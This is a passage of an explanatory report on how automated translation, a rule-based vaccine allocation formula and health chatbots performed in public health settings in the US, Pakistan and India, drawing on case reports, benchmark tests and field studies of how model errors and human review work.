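Machine translation was common beyond Virginia. Type Investigations reviewed 113 American public health websites in 2021 and found that 68 (60%) used it, alone or alongside other language help. Google supplied it in every case where the reporters could identify the provider. Google told them that people should verify translations in high-stakes situations such as public health. Type Investigations could not establish how many of the 68 had people check their translations, but thought that most states were unlikely to have enough translators for all the languages offered.

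A narrower count by Nicole Tensmeyer and colleagues, described in Public Health Post's *Vaccinations Lost in Translation*, gave a lower figure. They looked only at information about getting a vaccine on 52 government COVID-19 websites, and found professional translations on 27, machine translations on 17 and no translation on eight. Both counts show how many readers might have met an unchecked translation, not how many translations were wrong.

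A health department without a translator must choose between an unchecked translation and none. Mara Youdelman, a lawyer at the National Health Law Program, told Type Investigations that a wrong translation is "not better than nothing". Her claim is plausible for a sentence about whether people need a vaccine, but less convincing for a clinic's address or opening hours, where a clumsy translation would still get many people to the right place. The US Department of Justice strongly discourages federal programmes from using machine translation, but these websites still relied on it.

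The same legal group alleged in a complaint to the federal government that translations by the city and county of Los Angeles were up to 50% inaccurate. Public Health Post reports the figure but not whether software or people produced the translations, so the case can't be counted as a failure of AI. In Virginia, by contrast, the department acknowledged using Google Translate.

Services that relied on people had problems too. In January 2021 the Virginia Department of Health added a Spanish greeting to its hotline and described a service that connected callers with interpreters for 200 languages (*VDH Enhances Spanish and Other Additional Language Services on the ASK-VDH-3 Hotline*, 2021). The state opened a separate vaccination hotline the following month. Zowee Aquino, who worked for a non-profit serving Asian Americans, found that callers who asked for an interpreter there were briefly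 put on hold and then disconnected, according to KFF Health News' *‘Press 1 for English’*. A state spokesperson said that this had happened fewer than ten times, that agents had accidentally disconnected some callers, and that others may have hung up.

The state later added an option for other languages, but the recording announced it in English, so people who spoke no English had trouble reaching the interpreters. The state did not add spoken choices in Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese until 29 March, after KFF Health News had published its story. As with the mistranslated page, someone outside the department who worked with the affected community found the fault.

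### The Stanford vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had 5,000 first doses of COVID-19 vaccine to distribute among its staff. Only seven of its about 1,300 residents, who are doctors still in training, were on the first list, though many residents treated COVID-19 patients, according to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). The list did include senior doctors who were working from home. One anonymous resident said it also passed over some critical care and infectious-disease doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020).

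Stanford Medicine's vaccine formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, with higher scores meaning earlier doses. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) lists age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state health guidelines among the variables. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, explained that the formula was meant to favour higher-risk workers over 65 and under 25. Most residents fall between those ages. The formula also favoured people from heavily affected communities and those likely to catch the virus outside the hospital, while giving too little weight to exposure at work. According to a chief resident's email, residents were also at a disadvantage because they had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation. They probably lacked one because they rotate between units.

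The software Stanford used to allocate vaccines had not learned anything from data. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, stress that people wrote a set of rules and the software followed them. Karen Hao, who investigated the formula for MIT Technology Review, told the radio programme Marketplace that it was "not, in fact, that complex". Stanford's leaders at first blamed the software, and Tim Morrison, a director at the hospital, told protesting residents, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work" (BigDATAwire, 2020). The output was still an automated recommendation, because the software turned the rules into a ranking, but the case is weaker evidence about machine learning or language models, whose errors can be much harder to trace to a particular rule.

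Part of the dispute was about values. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, told The Stanford Daily that any choice of weights would give some group lower priority. Emphasising severe illness favours older workers, while emphasising direct contact with COVID-19 patients favours residents. Jeffrey Bien, a Stanford cancer doctor in training, told Ross and Brodwin that preventing deaths and preventing infections would lead to different designs.

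Ross and Brodwin consider the actual risk of infection far more important than the theoretical risk implied by age and usual job. They compare a 68-year-old clinician who now sees patients only by video with a resident who meets dozens of infected patients a day. This comparison does not settle who should come first. Suppose the older clinician is 100 times as likely as the resident to die if infected. If the sole aim is to prevent deaths among staff, the resident should come first only if they are more than 100 times as likely to catch the virus. Other aims, such as keeping the wards staffed, could still favour the resident.

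The missing location is a different kind of fault. Knowing where people worked mattered whether the priority was to prevent deaths or infections, but the field was blank for one of the most exposed groups in the hospital. The nomadic families missing from the vaccination register in the measles example would lose their doses in much the same way.

### Review at Stanford

Accounts differ on whether human reviewers approved the bad ranking or the hospital released it without completing a planned review. In Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020), a neurology resident told NPR that people had reviewed the results several times and that those who approved them were responsible. Sehgal told The Stanford Daily that the lists "were intended for review" but that staff had published them and treated them as final.

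The chief residents made a more serious allegation in a letter to Stanford's leaders on Thursday 17 December. They wrote that leaders had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the plan before its release. Sehgal declined to comment on whether leaders had known, but said that they began correcting course on Thursday morning. In a later email to staff, the leaders conceded that they should have acted more quickly. If the residents were right, people at the hospital knew about the error and had the authority to intervene, but let the list go out anyway.

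Approving names one at a time might not have revealed the problem. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to a 66-year-old doctor near the top of the list, since age was a sensible criterion. The pattern appears only when someone counts the residents among the first 5,000 people. Leonard wrote that the formula placed most residents within the first 10,000 doses, and that leaders had not recognised how few would fall within the first 5,000. A ranking can therefore look acceptable as a whole but exclude almost an entire group when supplies run out halfway down.

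Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that a trial run would have exposed this quickly. Stanford could have asked staff to enter their age, job and level of training, then checked the resulting allocation. This test, a job for a human over the loop, would also have let residents report that the form had no suitable location for them. Angela Primbas, a resident, told The Stanford Daily that residents, programme directors and department chairs had no part in the original decision.

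In response to the protest on 18 December, Stanford abandoned the formula and asked individual departments to list the people at highest risk. By the following Monday, nearly 4,000 staff who worked with patients had received a dose, including more than 600 residents and fellows (doctors in more specialised training). The new method still considered age and existing illness but put more weight on where people worked, and it ranked emergency, intensive care and COVID-19 units highest for exposure. Stanford also published a daily dashboard of vaccinations and gave chief residents a role in hospital committees.

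The change was disorganized at first. Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, asked colleagues on the first list to bring a resident to take the vaccine in their place. Residents told NPR that some could walk up and get a dose while others had to wait. The departments' lists reached many people the formula had missed, and department heads knew who was working on the wards. But nobody has published a comparison showing whether the lists were as fair to cleaners, food service workers and nurses as to doctors, who had protested and attracted press attention.

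### What case reports can and cannot show

Case reports are most useful for showing how a system can fail. A ministry could learn from the Stanford case to check its own data for empty fields and to count who would receive the first shipment, and from the Virginia case to test translations on people who have not seen the original. These checks are worth making even if such failures are rare, because they take little effort compared with withdrawing a public message or repeating an allocation.

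The reports cannot show how often automated outputs fail, because nobody has counted the outputs that worked. Virginia's website offered more than 90 languages, and the widely reported error concerned one sentence in Spanish. The other translations might have been nearly perfect or full of mistakes. Readers were most likely to notice an error in Spanish, since more than half of the nearly 1.4 million Virginians who speak a language other than English at home speak Spanish, according to Bell. A worse error in Amharic could have stayed online longer without any newspaper reporting it.

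Comparing places by their number of reported failures would be misleading. Suppose two health departments each publish ten serious mistranslations. Bilingual students and local reporters discover five of the first department's errors, and nobody discovers any of the second's. The first department looks worse in the press, but it may soon have the safer website because people are helping to correct it. Measuring error rates requires testing a fixed set of outputs, including those that nobody has complained about.

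News coverage also provides little evidence of how well human review works. Reporters rarely cover a dangerous sentence that a reviewer corrected before publication, so most publicly known cases are ones in which review failed or did not happen. Only the Stanford case includes a claim that people had reviewed the output, and Sehgal's account conflicts with that claim. Controlled experiments provide better evidence about reviewers.

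The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists Stanford's technique as machine learning, although Ross and Brodwin explain that it was a set of written rules. A count of machine-learning failures based on such entries would wrongly include this case. Much of the evidence about Stanford comes from unnamed residents and internal emails. These gave reporters details that the hospital would not provide, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

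Neither case shows whether people working alone would have done better. A professional translator would probably have avoided "no es necesaria", but might have taken days to finish a page that changed every week, and could not have covered 90 languages. A Stanford committee without a formula might have remembered the residents and still favoured its senior colleagues. A health department could test this for translation by giving the same pages to software, to professional translators, and to software followed by a human check. Readers who did not know which method had produced each version could report what they understood, and the department could compare serious errors, cost and delay.

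## Tests of language models on culturally specific health questions

Researchers can measure a language model's error rate, which case reports do not provide, by asking it a fixed set of questions. Several recent tests of this kind cover sexual and reproductive health in Pakistan and India. The subject is hard for software because many women there avoid naming sex, pregnancy or body parts directly, even to a doctor.

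### The Lahore study of indirect speech

Humayun, Zubair and Mustafa (2026), in *Between Myths and Metaphors*, collected phrases that patients use at a charitable hospital in Lahore, Pakistan, and tested whether language models understood them. They observed 40 consultations, interviewed ten patients, ten doctors and two nurses, and held five focus groups with 14 people in all. Patients could rarely recall their own phrases when asked, so the researchers came to rely on watching consultations and questioning clinicians.

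Some of the phrases are euphemisms for taboo subjects, such as "meeting the husband" for sex. Others are everyday shorthand, such as "big operation" for a caesarean. Patients who lack a medical word may describe what they feel, such as "inside is falling out" for a prolapse. A few expressions refer to folk beliefs, such as *athra*, a curse that some people blame for repeated miscarriages and regard as contagious. Patients also pointed to the place that hurt, which a text chatbot cannot see.

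The researchers turned this material into 71 prompts in Roman Urdu, the Latin-letter form of Urdu that most Pakistanis use in text messages. They told each of five models to act as a gynaecologist in a public hospital, use simple words, and return both the medical term and a reply to the patient. They marked each answer right or wrong based on what they had learned at the hospital, and a practising gynaecologist separately marked the three best models.

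| Model | Correct according to the researchers | Correct according to the gynaecologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 81% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 56% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 32% | Not marked |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 16% | Not marked |

The two top-scoring models, both commercial, did far better than the three that anyone can download. In the gynaecologist's scoring, GPT-4o and Claude differed by only about five answers. Humayun and colleagues ran prompts with and without context but do not report separate scores for the two, or for each type of expression. A health ministry therefore cannot tell from the study whether euphemisms are harder for the models than shorthand, or how much adding context would help.

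The paper lists phrases that every model misread, including "bacha normal hai?", literally "is the child normal?". A model that takes the words at face value will answer about the baby's health. But on Lahore's maternity wards, "normal" has come to mean a vaginal birth, and the patient often wants to know whether she will need a caesarean. If the chatbot assures her that everything looks normal, she may conclude that she won't need surgery.

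The scores do not show the models' error on another phrase. A patient who writes "mujhy pishab wali jaga dard hoti hai", or "I hurt in the urine area", may mean the urinary tract, but women also use "urine area" for the vagina, out of modesty or because they do not distinguish the two. All three of the best models diagnosed a urinary infection. The marking scheme gave credit for any single plausible meaning, so this answer could count as correct even though it would lead to the wrong treatment for a woman with a vaginal infection. A doctor would ask exactly where the pain was, but the models did not ask when a term seemed to match one diagnosis.

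The same tendency is more dangerous with *rasoli*, a word for a growth that patients use for fibroids, cysts, polyps and ectopic pregnancies. The models typically answered only about fibroids, although an ectopic pregnancy can be fatal. Humayun and colleagues therefore warn that their scores overstate how well the models did.

The marks also depended on who gave them. In the researchers' experience, "baby ko sugar" ("the baby has sugar") had always meant diabetes in the pregnant mother, so they marked GPT-OSS wrong for answering about low blood sugar in a newborn. The gynaecologist accepted both meanings. She was the only specialist who marked the answers, and another might have disagreed with her.

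Clinicians misread patients too. One doctor said that doctors early in their careers can easily mistake "is the child normal?" for a question about the baby's health, and a less experienced doctor in a focus group had never heard of *athra*. Someone fluent in Urdu could therefore approve a wrong answer without noticing if they didn't know how patients talk on the wards.

Formal vocabulary does not solve the problem. The researchers asked 15 doctors about the Urdu terms for the vagina used in textbooks and on medicine packets, and none recognised them. A translation into correct textbook Urdu could fail because hardly anyone knows the words, which is a different problem from the double meaning of the common words in Virginia's "no es necesaria".

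Even when a model interpreted the phrase correctly, its reply was not always usable. Gemma and Llama sometimes switched to Hindi, Telugu or Russian script, and GPT-OSS used Hindi words that are uncommon in Pakistan. Some accurate explanations of sterilisation and ectopic pregnancy were too technical for patients with little schooling. The models also used masculine verb forms at times, which could put off a woman who would discuss such matters only with a female doctor.

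### An Indian chatbot on OpenAI's benchmark

Marking thousands of answers by hand is too slow, so developers also use software. OpenAI built HealthBench, a standard test, from 5,000 realistic health conversations. Each conversation has its own criteria, developed with physicians, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An automated grader checks the criteria one by one and awards the full points for each one the answer meets.

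In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to assess Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that advises women in an underserved community in Mumbai on reproductive health. They found 637 relevant queries and kept the 330 single-message ones. Myna Bolo answered 244 of these but could not answer the other 86, mainly because they mentioned places outside its knowledge base, such as Egypt or Germany, or required expert knowledge, such as diagnostic codes.

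The grader gave the 244 answers consistently low scores, although local health professionals had rated several of them highly. Two reviewers then looked for the reasons. When a user asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla, and advised cooking them thoroughly, but the grading criteria were based on fish sold in the United States.

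When asked what a contraceptive coil costs, the chatbot Myna Bolo said that government hospitals fit it free and that pharmacies sell the copper type for about 150 to 300 rupees. It lost marks for not mentioning American insurance or a price in dollars. When asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, with no country named, it replied that India does not prohibit it and suggested a shawl for privacy. The criteria required the answer to cover American legal protections and compare countries.

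A good answer can get a poor mark when the criteria assume an American patient. Suppose the criteria for the coil question gave 5 points each for side effects, when to see a doctor, American insurance and the price in dollars. A complete answer for a woman in Mumbai would score 10 out of 20. An answer that covered only insurance and the dollar price would also score 10, though it would be useless to her.

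Software cannot simply replace people as the check on a chatbot, because the grader can apply every criterion correctly and still mark down a good answer when the criteria suit another country. A ministry that blocked low-scoring answers would block sound local advice, and a developer who tuned Myna Bolo for a higher score would fill its replies with American law. Someone who knows Mumbai has to decide what a good answer contains. Software could then apply that decision to thousands of answers, with people checking a sample of its marks. Dey and colleagues similarly want to keep HealthBench but add criteria that account for region and date.

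The study is weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Both reviewers co-wrote the paper, and the organisation that built Myna Bolo checked the themes they identified. The main text gives seven examples but no count of the low marks that had a cultural cause, and some of the answers may simply have been poor. HealthBench's queries are mostly in English, so the results provide little evidence of how the chatbot handles Hindi, Marathi or Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters.

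In one example that may show a clinical failing, a 28-year-old writes that she gave birth two weeks ago, cries every day and sleeps badly. She does not know how to find therapy or whether she can see a doctor, and she asks for medicines, perhaps herbal, or home remedies. The chatbot Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and consulting a doctor. By HealthBench's standard, the reply should have included examples of medicines, including the antidepressant sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that women in India cannot get these drugs without a prescription, and that Myna Bolo's designers did not want it to suggest medication.

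That is a fair reason for leaving out drug names, but Americans need a prescription for sertraline too. The answer, as the paper summarises it, also has gaps that would matter in any country. It does not mention that she might harm herself or her baby, say how soon she should see a doctor, or explain how to reach one, which was part of her question. A psychiatrist in Mumbai might have given it a low mark for these reasons. The grader may have been right that the answer was poor, even if its criterion was bad, and reviewers looking for cultural bias could easily have overlooked this.

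Ambiguity caused trouble here, as it did in Lahore. Another query reads "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??". Myna Bolo answered as if 48 meant hours, while HealthBench's criteria were written as if it meant the woman's age. The reviewers defend the chatbot's reading because its designers intended it for women before menopause. But a 48-year-old could still write to it, and the safest reply would be to ask the user what 48 means.

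### Cultural cues and misplaced trust

A developer might respond to such failures by making a chatbot sound more local, but any trust this gains is useful only if the advice is right. In the Lahore study, Claude often used religious phrases in its replies. After a miscarriage, it consoled the patient with "Allah ka faisla hai" ("it is God's decision") and still recommended medical follow-up. Humayun and colleagues suggest that such language may increase comfort and trust.

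Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested this risk with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers were accredited social health activists (ASHAs), women who support families in their own communities through pregnancy, birth and childhood vaccination. In August 2024 the researchers showed them still images of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same advice in different voices.

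The neutral answer to a question about the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis was that babies should have it at birth or, failing that, within a year. A second version added that 84% of ASHAs in the area give it at birth. The third attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA, and the fourth cited health department guidelines.

The workers preferred the fellow ASHA's version, which won 53 of its 61 side-by-side comparisons. The health department's version won 11. Each worker then read four exchanges, some containing deliberately wrong advice, and said whether she would follow the advice. Two exchanges concerned routine matters with a clear answer in ASHA training, and two concerned contested situations, such as a family that opposes a hospital birth.

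| Voice of the chatbot | Routine: followed correct advice | Routine: followed wrong advice | Contested: followed correct advice | Contested: followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| What most ASHAs do | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health department | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

One worker accepted the false advice that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard of such a rule, but the message said that another ASHA from her health centre had advised the same, and she thought it might be an update she had not been trained on. The official style instead made a colleague slow down, compare the advice with what she knew and spot the mistake.

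These percentages rest on few answers, and imply that workers followed 34 of 36 wrong answers in the fellow ASHA's voice and 2 of 25 in the health department's. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rates could be quite different in a larger group. The finding also may not apply to the public. ASHAs know the department's guidelines from their training and can notice when a supposed guideline contradicts them, but most parents cannot. In a community that distrusts the government, an official voice might lead people to reject correct advice.

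Which voice does more good depends partly on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose it answers 1,000 contested questions and makes 50 errors. At the rates in the table, workers who hear a fellow ASHA follow about 890 correct answers and all 50 wrong ones. Workers who hear the health department follow about 845 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. The ASHA voice leads to about 45 more good decisions and about as many more bad ones. The health department voice is better if the chatbot is wrong more than 5% of the time, or if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. On routine questions, workers who heard the ASHA voice followed fewer correct answers and more wrong ones.

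Wadhwa and colleagues recommend that chatbots switch between voices according to the situation, and that developers judge chatbots by whether users follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. To switch, the software would have to recognise contested questions, which users may phrase indirectly. The researchers made up the peer messages in their study, and told participants so at the end of each session, but a chatbot in real use would need actual colleagues to quote.

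### What has changed with newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the ones that did best in Lahore, so those scores are already dated. *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Dey, S et al., 2026) allows a partial comparison between generations. Dey and colleagues gave 15 models 4,161 questions, mostly in Hinglish, drawn from a chatbot pilot with 488 women in Mumbai's informal settlements.

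The models' task was to sort the questions into 8 topics and 40 subtopics, such as abortion under pregnancy, not to answer them. A chatbot that picks the wrong subtopic may retrieve the wrong information. If a ministry wants pregnancy questions to go to a nurse, the software also has to recognise them.

| Model | Topic correct | Topic and subtopic correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 88.6% | 68.3% |
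| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 88.2% | 67.5% |
| Sarvam-M (Sarvam AI) | 86.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters (Meta) | 85.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (Meta) | 76.9% | 49.1% |
| Airavata (AI4Bharat) | 58.1% | 22.6% |

GPT-5 came first, but its lead over GPT-4o, which is more than a year older, is small enough that it could be due to chance. Size seems to have mattered more than age, since the larger Llama did much better than the smaller one. Training data probably mattered too, since Sarvam-M, a free model built for Indian languages, slightly outperformed a Llama almost three times its size. However, Airavata, which was built for Hindi, did poorly.

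Euphemisms and local expressions remained a common cause of error. One woman asked "safaiya kaise karwate hain?", which literally refers to cleaning but means "how is an abortion done?". Women in Lahore used the same euphemism. Of the six models compared more closely, only GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the question correctly. All six failed on a question about "test tube" treatment, meaning fertility treatment, perhaps because the woman had also written "family planning".

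Only 26 of the 4,161 questions were about abortion. A model could get all of them wrong and lose just 0.6 percentage points from its overall score, so a ministry would need separate scores for the subjects where mistakes are most dangerous.

Some of the recorded errors may be matters of opinion. The annotators classified a question about whether Muslims accept family planning under family planning, and GPT-5 was marked wrong for classifying it differently. A reasonable person might have chosen the scheme's category for religious norms. The annotators also had detailed definitions that the models did not receive, which probably lowered the models' scores.

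The Lahore and Mumbai results suggest that the crudest failures, such as a sudden switch to Russian script, mostly affect weaker models. Strong models still misread local phrases. The Mumbai test only asked models to choose a category, so it does not show whether strong models have become more likely to ask for clarification. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and later models may do better. A ministry should therefore run local validation on the exact model it plans to deploy, and repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model.

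### From a correct answer to better health

A correct answer improves a patient's health only if she understands it, can act on it and can get care. One patient in Lahore told the researchers that her in-laws did not let her make friends. A chatbot might correctly advise her to see a doctor, but her family could still stop her from going. A flawed chatbot, on the other hand, might help a woman who has nobody else to ask. A score of 82% does not measure whether using the chatbot would leave her better off.

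The Rajasthan experiment comes closest to measuring behaviour, but it recorded only what workers told a researcher they would do after looking at a picture. Wadhwa and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 89 randomised trials in which messages about social norms, delivered through text messages, posters and print, had almost no average effect. A chatbot that replies to the user personally may have more influence, whether helpful or harmful.

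A health authority could compare a chatbot with its existing telephone advice by offering the chatbot in randomly chosen districts and keeping the telephone advice in the others. Deaths would be a poor measure in most such trials. At Pakistan's 2023 rate of 155 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, which Humayun and colleagues take from WHO, a trial covering 10,000 births would include about 16 deaths, too few to detect any but a very large effect. The authority could instead count how many women with a warning sign, such as heavy bleeding, reached a clinic within a day.

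## What health workers and communities report

Field studies and interviews cover what happens before and after a chatbot answers, such as whether a woman feels able to ask a question and who else in the household sees the reply. Most available studies are small and concern reproductive or maternal health in South Asia.

### What counted as culture in Mumbai

The Myna Mahila Foundation, the charity behind Myna Bolo, paid women from a poor migrant neighbourhood in Mumbai to test a reproductive health chatbot before its wider release. In *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?*, Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,118 of the questions the women asked between late December 2023 and mid-March 2024, along with the chatbot's answers. They also held two focus groups with the women, interviewed the charity's staff, and read the messages that its health professionals and developers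 exchanged while correcting the software.

They defined culture as the shared values, norms, codes, roles and assumptions that shape how members of a group think and behave. "Codes" include the everyday words women use in place of medical terms, and "roles" include what a family expects of a wife.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4. It translated each question from Hinglish into English, searched the charity's medical documents, and wrote an answer in the role of an experienced Indian woman gynaecologist. It then swapped medical terms for local words, using a dictionary that staff kept updating.

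It handled several delicate questions well. When a woman asked what to do if her religion forbids surgery, it listed contraceptives that need no operation and suggested that she talk to a doctor and a religious leader. When another asked how to make sure she had a boy, it told her that no method was reliable.

Many of the chatbot's failures began with language. One woman asked "baccha kyu nahi rukta", meaning "why can't I get pregnant?", and the chatbot interpreted this as asking why a baby would not stop crying. The verb *rukna* can mean "to stop" or "to stay". A doctor at the charity noticed that the chatbot also confused *rukna* with the similar verb *rokna*, and explained that the two verbs refer to miscarriage and abortion. Women in the neighbourhood used the English word "abortion" for both, so even a fluent reader might have to ask which had happened.

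The translation step also added errors. It turned a question about how important one's job is for family planning into one about "your job", so the chatbot described its own work as an adviser.

A woman who asked whether condoms cause HIV received a more dangerous answer. It began with "Yes" and then said that using a condom every time is important for protection. Deva and colleagues call the answer scientifically accurate but a missed chance to correct a misconception. That assessment is generous, because someone who already suspects condoms could easily read the "Yes" as confirmation.

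They used such cases to build a framework with four layers of context. The table lists each layer with a problem from the tests and the kind of remedy they propose.

| Layer | What it covers | Problem in the tests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Law, medical consensus | An answer about family planning for a 15-year-old left out the age of consent, which is 18 in India | Add Indian law to the chatbot's documents |
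| Regional | Language, script, access to care | A woman with no money got no details of free services | Suggest free or local services |
| Community | Religion, dialect, diet, gender roles | The chatbot used formal Hindi that many users would not understand | Keep a dictionary of local words |
| Individual | Household, privacy, age, literacy | A newly married woman under pressure to have children got a list of contraceptives and no advice about her family | Add suggestions for dealing with relatives |

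Staff can correct the societal layer once for everybody. The individual layer differs for each user, so the chatbot has to ask about it, and women did not always answer. One woman wanted to know why she was not getting pregnant. When the chatbot asked about her cycle and weight, she said she didn't know anything and asked it to list the causes.

The charity also learned little from asking users to rate the answers. The women gave consistently high ratings and never used the comment box. In the focus groups, however, they complained that the chatbot told them to see a doctor without giving them enough information. They were using it because they had nobody else to ask. The charity responded by adding telephone consultations with a doctor.

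### Silence and shared phones in Lahore

For *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* ("There are no questions"), Hameed, Umar and colleagues (2026) introduced 48 pregnant women to a WhatsApp chatbot at a teaching hospital and a private clinic in Lahore, starting in July 2025. By September only nine had used it, five of them more than once. The researchers also interviewed women, observed waiting rooms and held two focus groups with six gynaecologists.

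Families influenced whether women took part. One woman agreed to an interview but said she had to consult her husband first. She returned and said, "Yes, I can talk to you now." Hameed and colleagues discuss this under the heading of proxy consent, although she gave her own consent after consulting him. The doctors described something closer to relatives deciding for the woman. One said that women in their first pregnancy have "the least autonomy—often none".

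A 20-year-old who liked the chatbot asked whether it would cause problems in her household. The researchers assured her that her chats would stay private on her phone. She replied that she understood that, but wanted to know whether what the chatbot said would affect her home life. A privacy setting cannot remove that risk, because the trouble may start when she acts on advice that her mother-in-law rejects.

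About 71% of the women had their own smartphone, 21% shared one and 8% had none. Even women with their own phones had limited privacy, because husbands took the phones when they went out, in-laws monitored them and children interrupted the women's chats.

Many women did not ask questions even when they were ill, which the researchers connect with *bardasht*, or endurance. One teacher, in her ninth month of pregnancy and admitted to hospital with gestational diabetes, was struggling to breathe. She had not sought help earlier because she believed this was "just what a mother has to endure", so a nurse on the loop would have seen no question from her.

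Hameed and colleagues therefore want chatbots to respond to statements as well as questions, offer one-tap check-ins, and pass a woman's complaint to a clinician in her own words. Their suggested reply to a woman who types "sometimes tired" is less convincing. It says that tiredness is common in pregnancy and offers gentle ways to manage energy, without asking diagnostic questions. But tiredness can also be a sign of anaemia, which some women in the study mentioned only after saying they had no questions. The suggested reply could encourage women to keep enduring their tiredness. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual health chatbot that 13 young women tried for 14 days. It took the opposite approach, treating suffering that users considered normal as a legitimate health concern.

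Family control was only one possible reason for the low use. The hospital blocked phone signals in its outpatient department, severe flooding disrupted attendance, and women waiting for a consultation feared missing their turn. Only two or three women responded to remote follow-up in the first round, so it is hard to tell how many of the 39 non-users were non-users because of relatives and how many had no connection or no interest.

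### Passing a question to a human expert

Escalation is meant to handle questions a chatbot cannot answer. ASHABot serves ASHAs, the Indian community health workers who took part in the Rajasthan experiment. According to Hameed and colleagues, it combines GPT-4 with a selected set of documents and escalates some questions to auxiliary nurse midwives, who staff local health centres. ASHAs can use it to ask questions without stigma. However, its evaluation mainly measured activity, such as the number of messages and escalations, which does not show whether a midwife's reply was correct or came in time to help a patient.

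Midwives may seek advice from a chatbot as well as serve as the experts for one. IDR, an Indian publication on social issues, reports that the charity ARMMAN runs a chatbot for auxiliary nurse midwives, many of whom serve large populations with little specialist support. The midwives ask it when high blood pressure in pregnancy becomes dangerous and how to respond to severe anaemia. ARMMAN passes questions outside the chatbot's scope to its own doctors and public health experts.

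Passing a chatbot's unresolved questions to a person can fail when the reply is delayed, as sometimes happened with Disha Didi, the Ipas Development Foundation's chatbot for adolescent girls. Girls used so many words for menstruation that staff could not keep the question bank up to date, and the chatbot often gave wrong responses. Ipas had counsellors follow up on unresolved questions by chat, but the girl was not always available when a counsellor came online. It then switched to a live helpline, open from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. every day. The helpline shortens the wait, but some girls may find it harder to speak about periods than to type. Many households have only one phone, and a resident of West Bengal told IDR that a father might ask why his daughter was looking up such things.

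Escalation also creates work. Suppose 1,000 health workers each send a chatbot two questions a day, and it refers 5% of the questions to midwives. The midwives then have to write 100 replies a day on top of their other duties. If the programme asks three midwives about each question, to guard against one person's mistake, they have to write 300.

Someone must also combine the three replies. Taking the majority view is reasonable for a question about vaccine timing, but if the question is about a local custom, two midwives who have never heard of it could outvote the one who has. A language model could merge the replies into one message, but a midwife would need to check that the result still matched what she meant.

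All of this depends on the software detecting when a person should step in. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* that their Indian system identified 86.7% of the emergencies in a test set of 150 items. A chatbot can also give a wrong answer without signalling any doubt, as with the question about condoms and HIV, and fail to refer the user to anyone.

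Audits can find some of these errors later. ARMMAN's experts reviewed all of the first 500 queries during the initial rollout and now review 5% of queries each month. This is a sensible use of doctors' time, but a small sample can easily miss a rare subject. If 20 users a month ask about the same local remedy, a random 5% sample has about a 36% chance of including none of their questions (0.95²⁰). Reviewers could reduce this risk by reading every answer on the most dangerous subjects and sampling the rest.

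### The fear that AI will label beliefs as misinformation

Correct medical advice can still offend people if it treats their customs as ignorance. In *OpenBloom*, Hua, Daruka and colleagues (2026) explored this with an app that turns articles about reproductive health into multiple-choice questions. They collected the views of 34 university students, mostly women and nearly half of them Indian, through surveys and interviews. Eight of the students took part in two focus groups.

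All eight considered human oversight essential. Four warned that AI might label culturally significant beliefs as misinformation when religion or custom differs from medical consensus. These four were in the same group, so the concern may have begun with one person and spread in the discussion.

The concern was also a prediction. Students who had tried the app and commented on its cultural sensitivity found nothing inappropriate. They complained instead that many questions just reworded sentences from the article. The test may have been too easy, because students chose the articles themselves and the app had few chances to contradict anyone's beliefs.

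One participant explained why a factual correction might not help. Her mother had taught her to wash her hair during menstruation because periods make a woman "dirty". She knew this was untrue and still did it "as a cultural practice". A chatbot that warned her about misinformation would tell her nothing new and might make her less willing to ask about something serious. But participants also discussed myths about virginity, which can lead to invasive testing. Three of them considered cultural knowledge and medical science equally valid, a view that is much harder to defend when a belief leads to physical harm.

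Deva and colleagues propose that in such conflicts a chatbot should leave harmless practices alone and present evidence against harmful ones without insulting the people who follow them. In either case, it should suggest talking to a doctor and a community leader.

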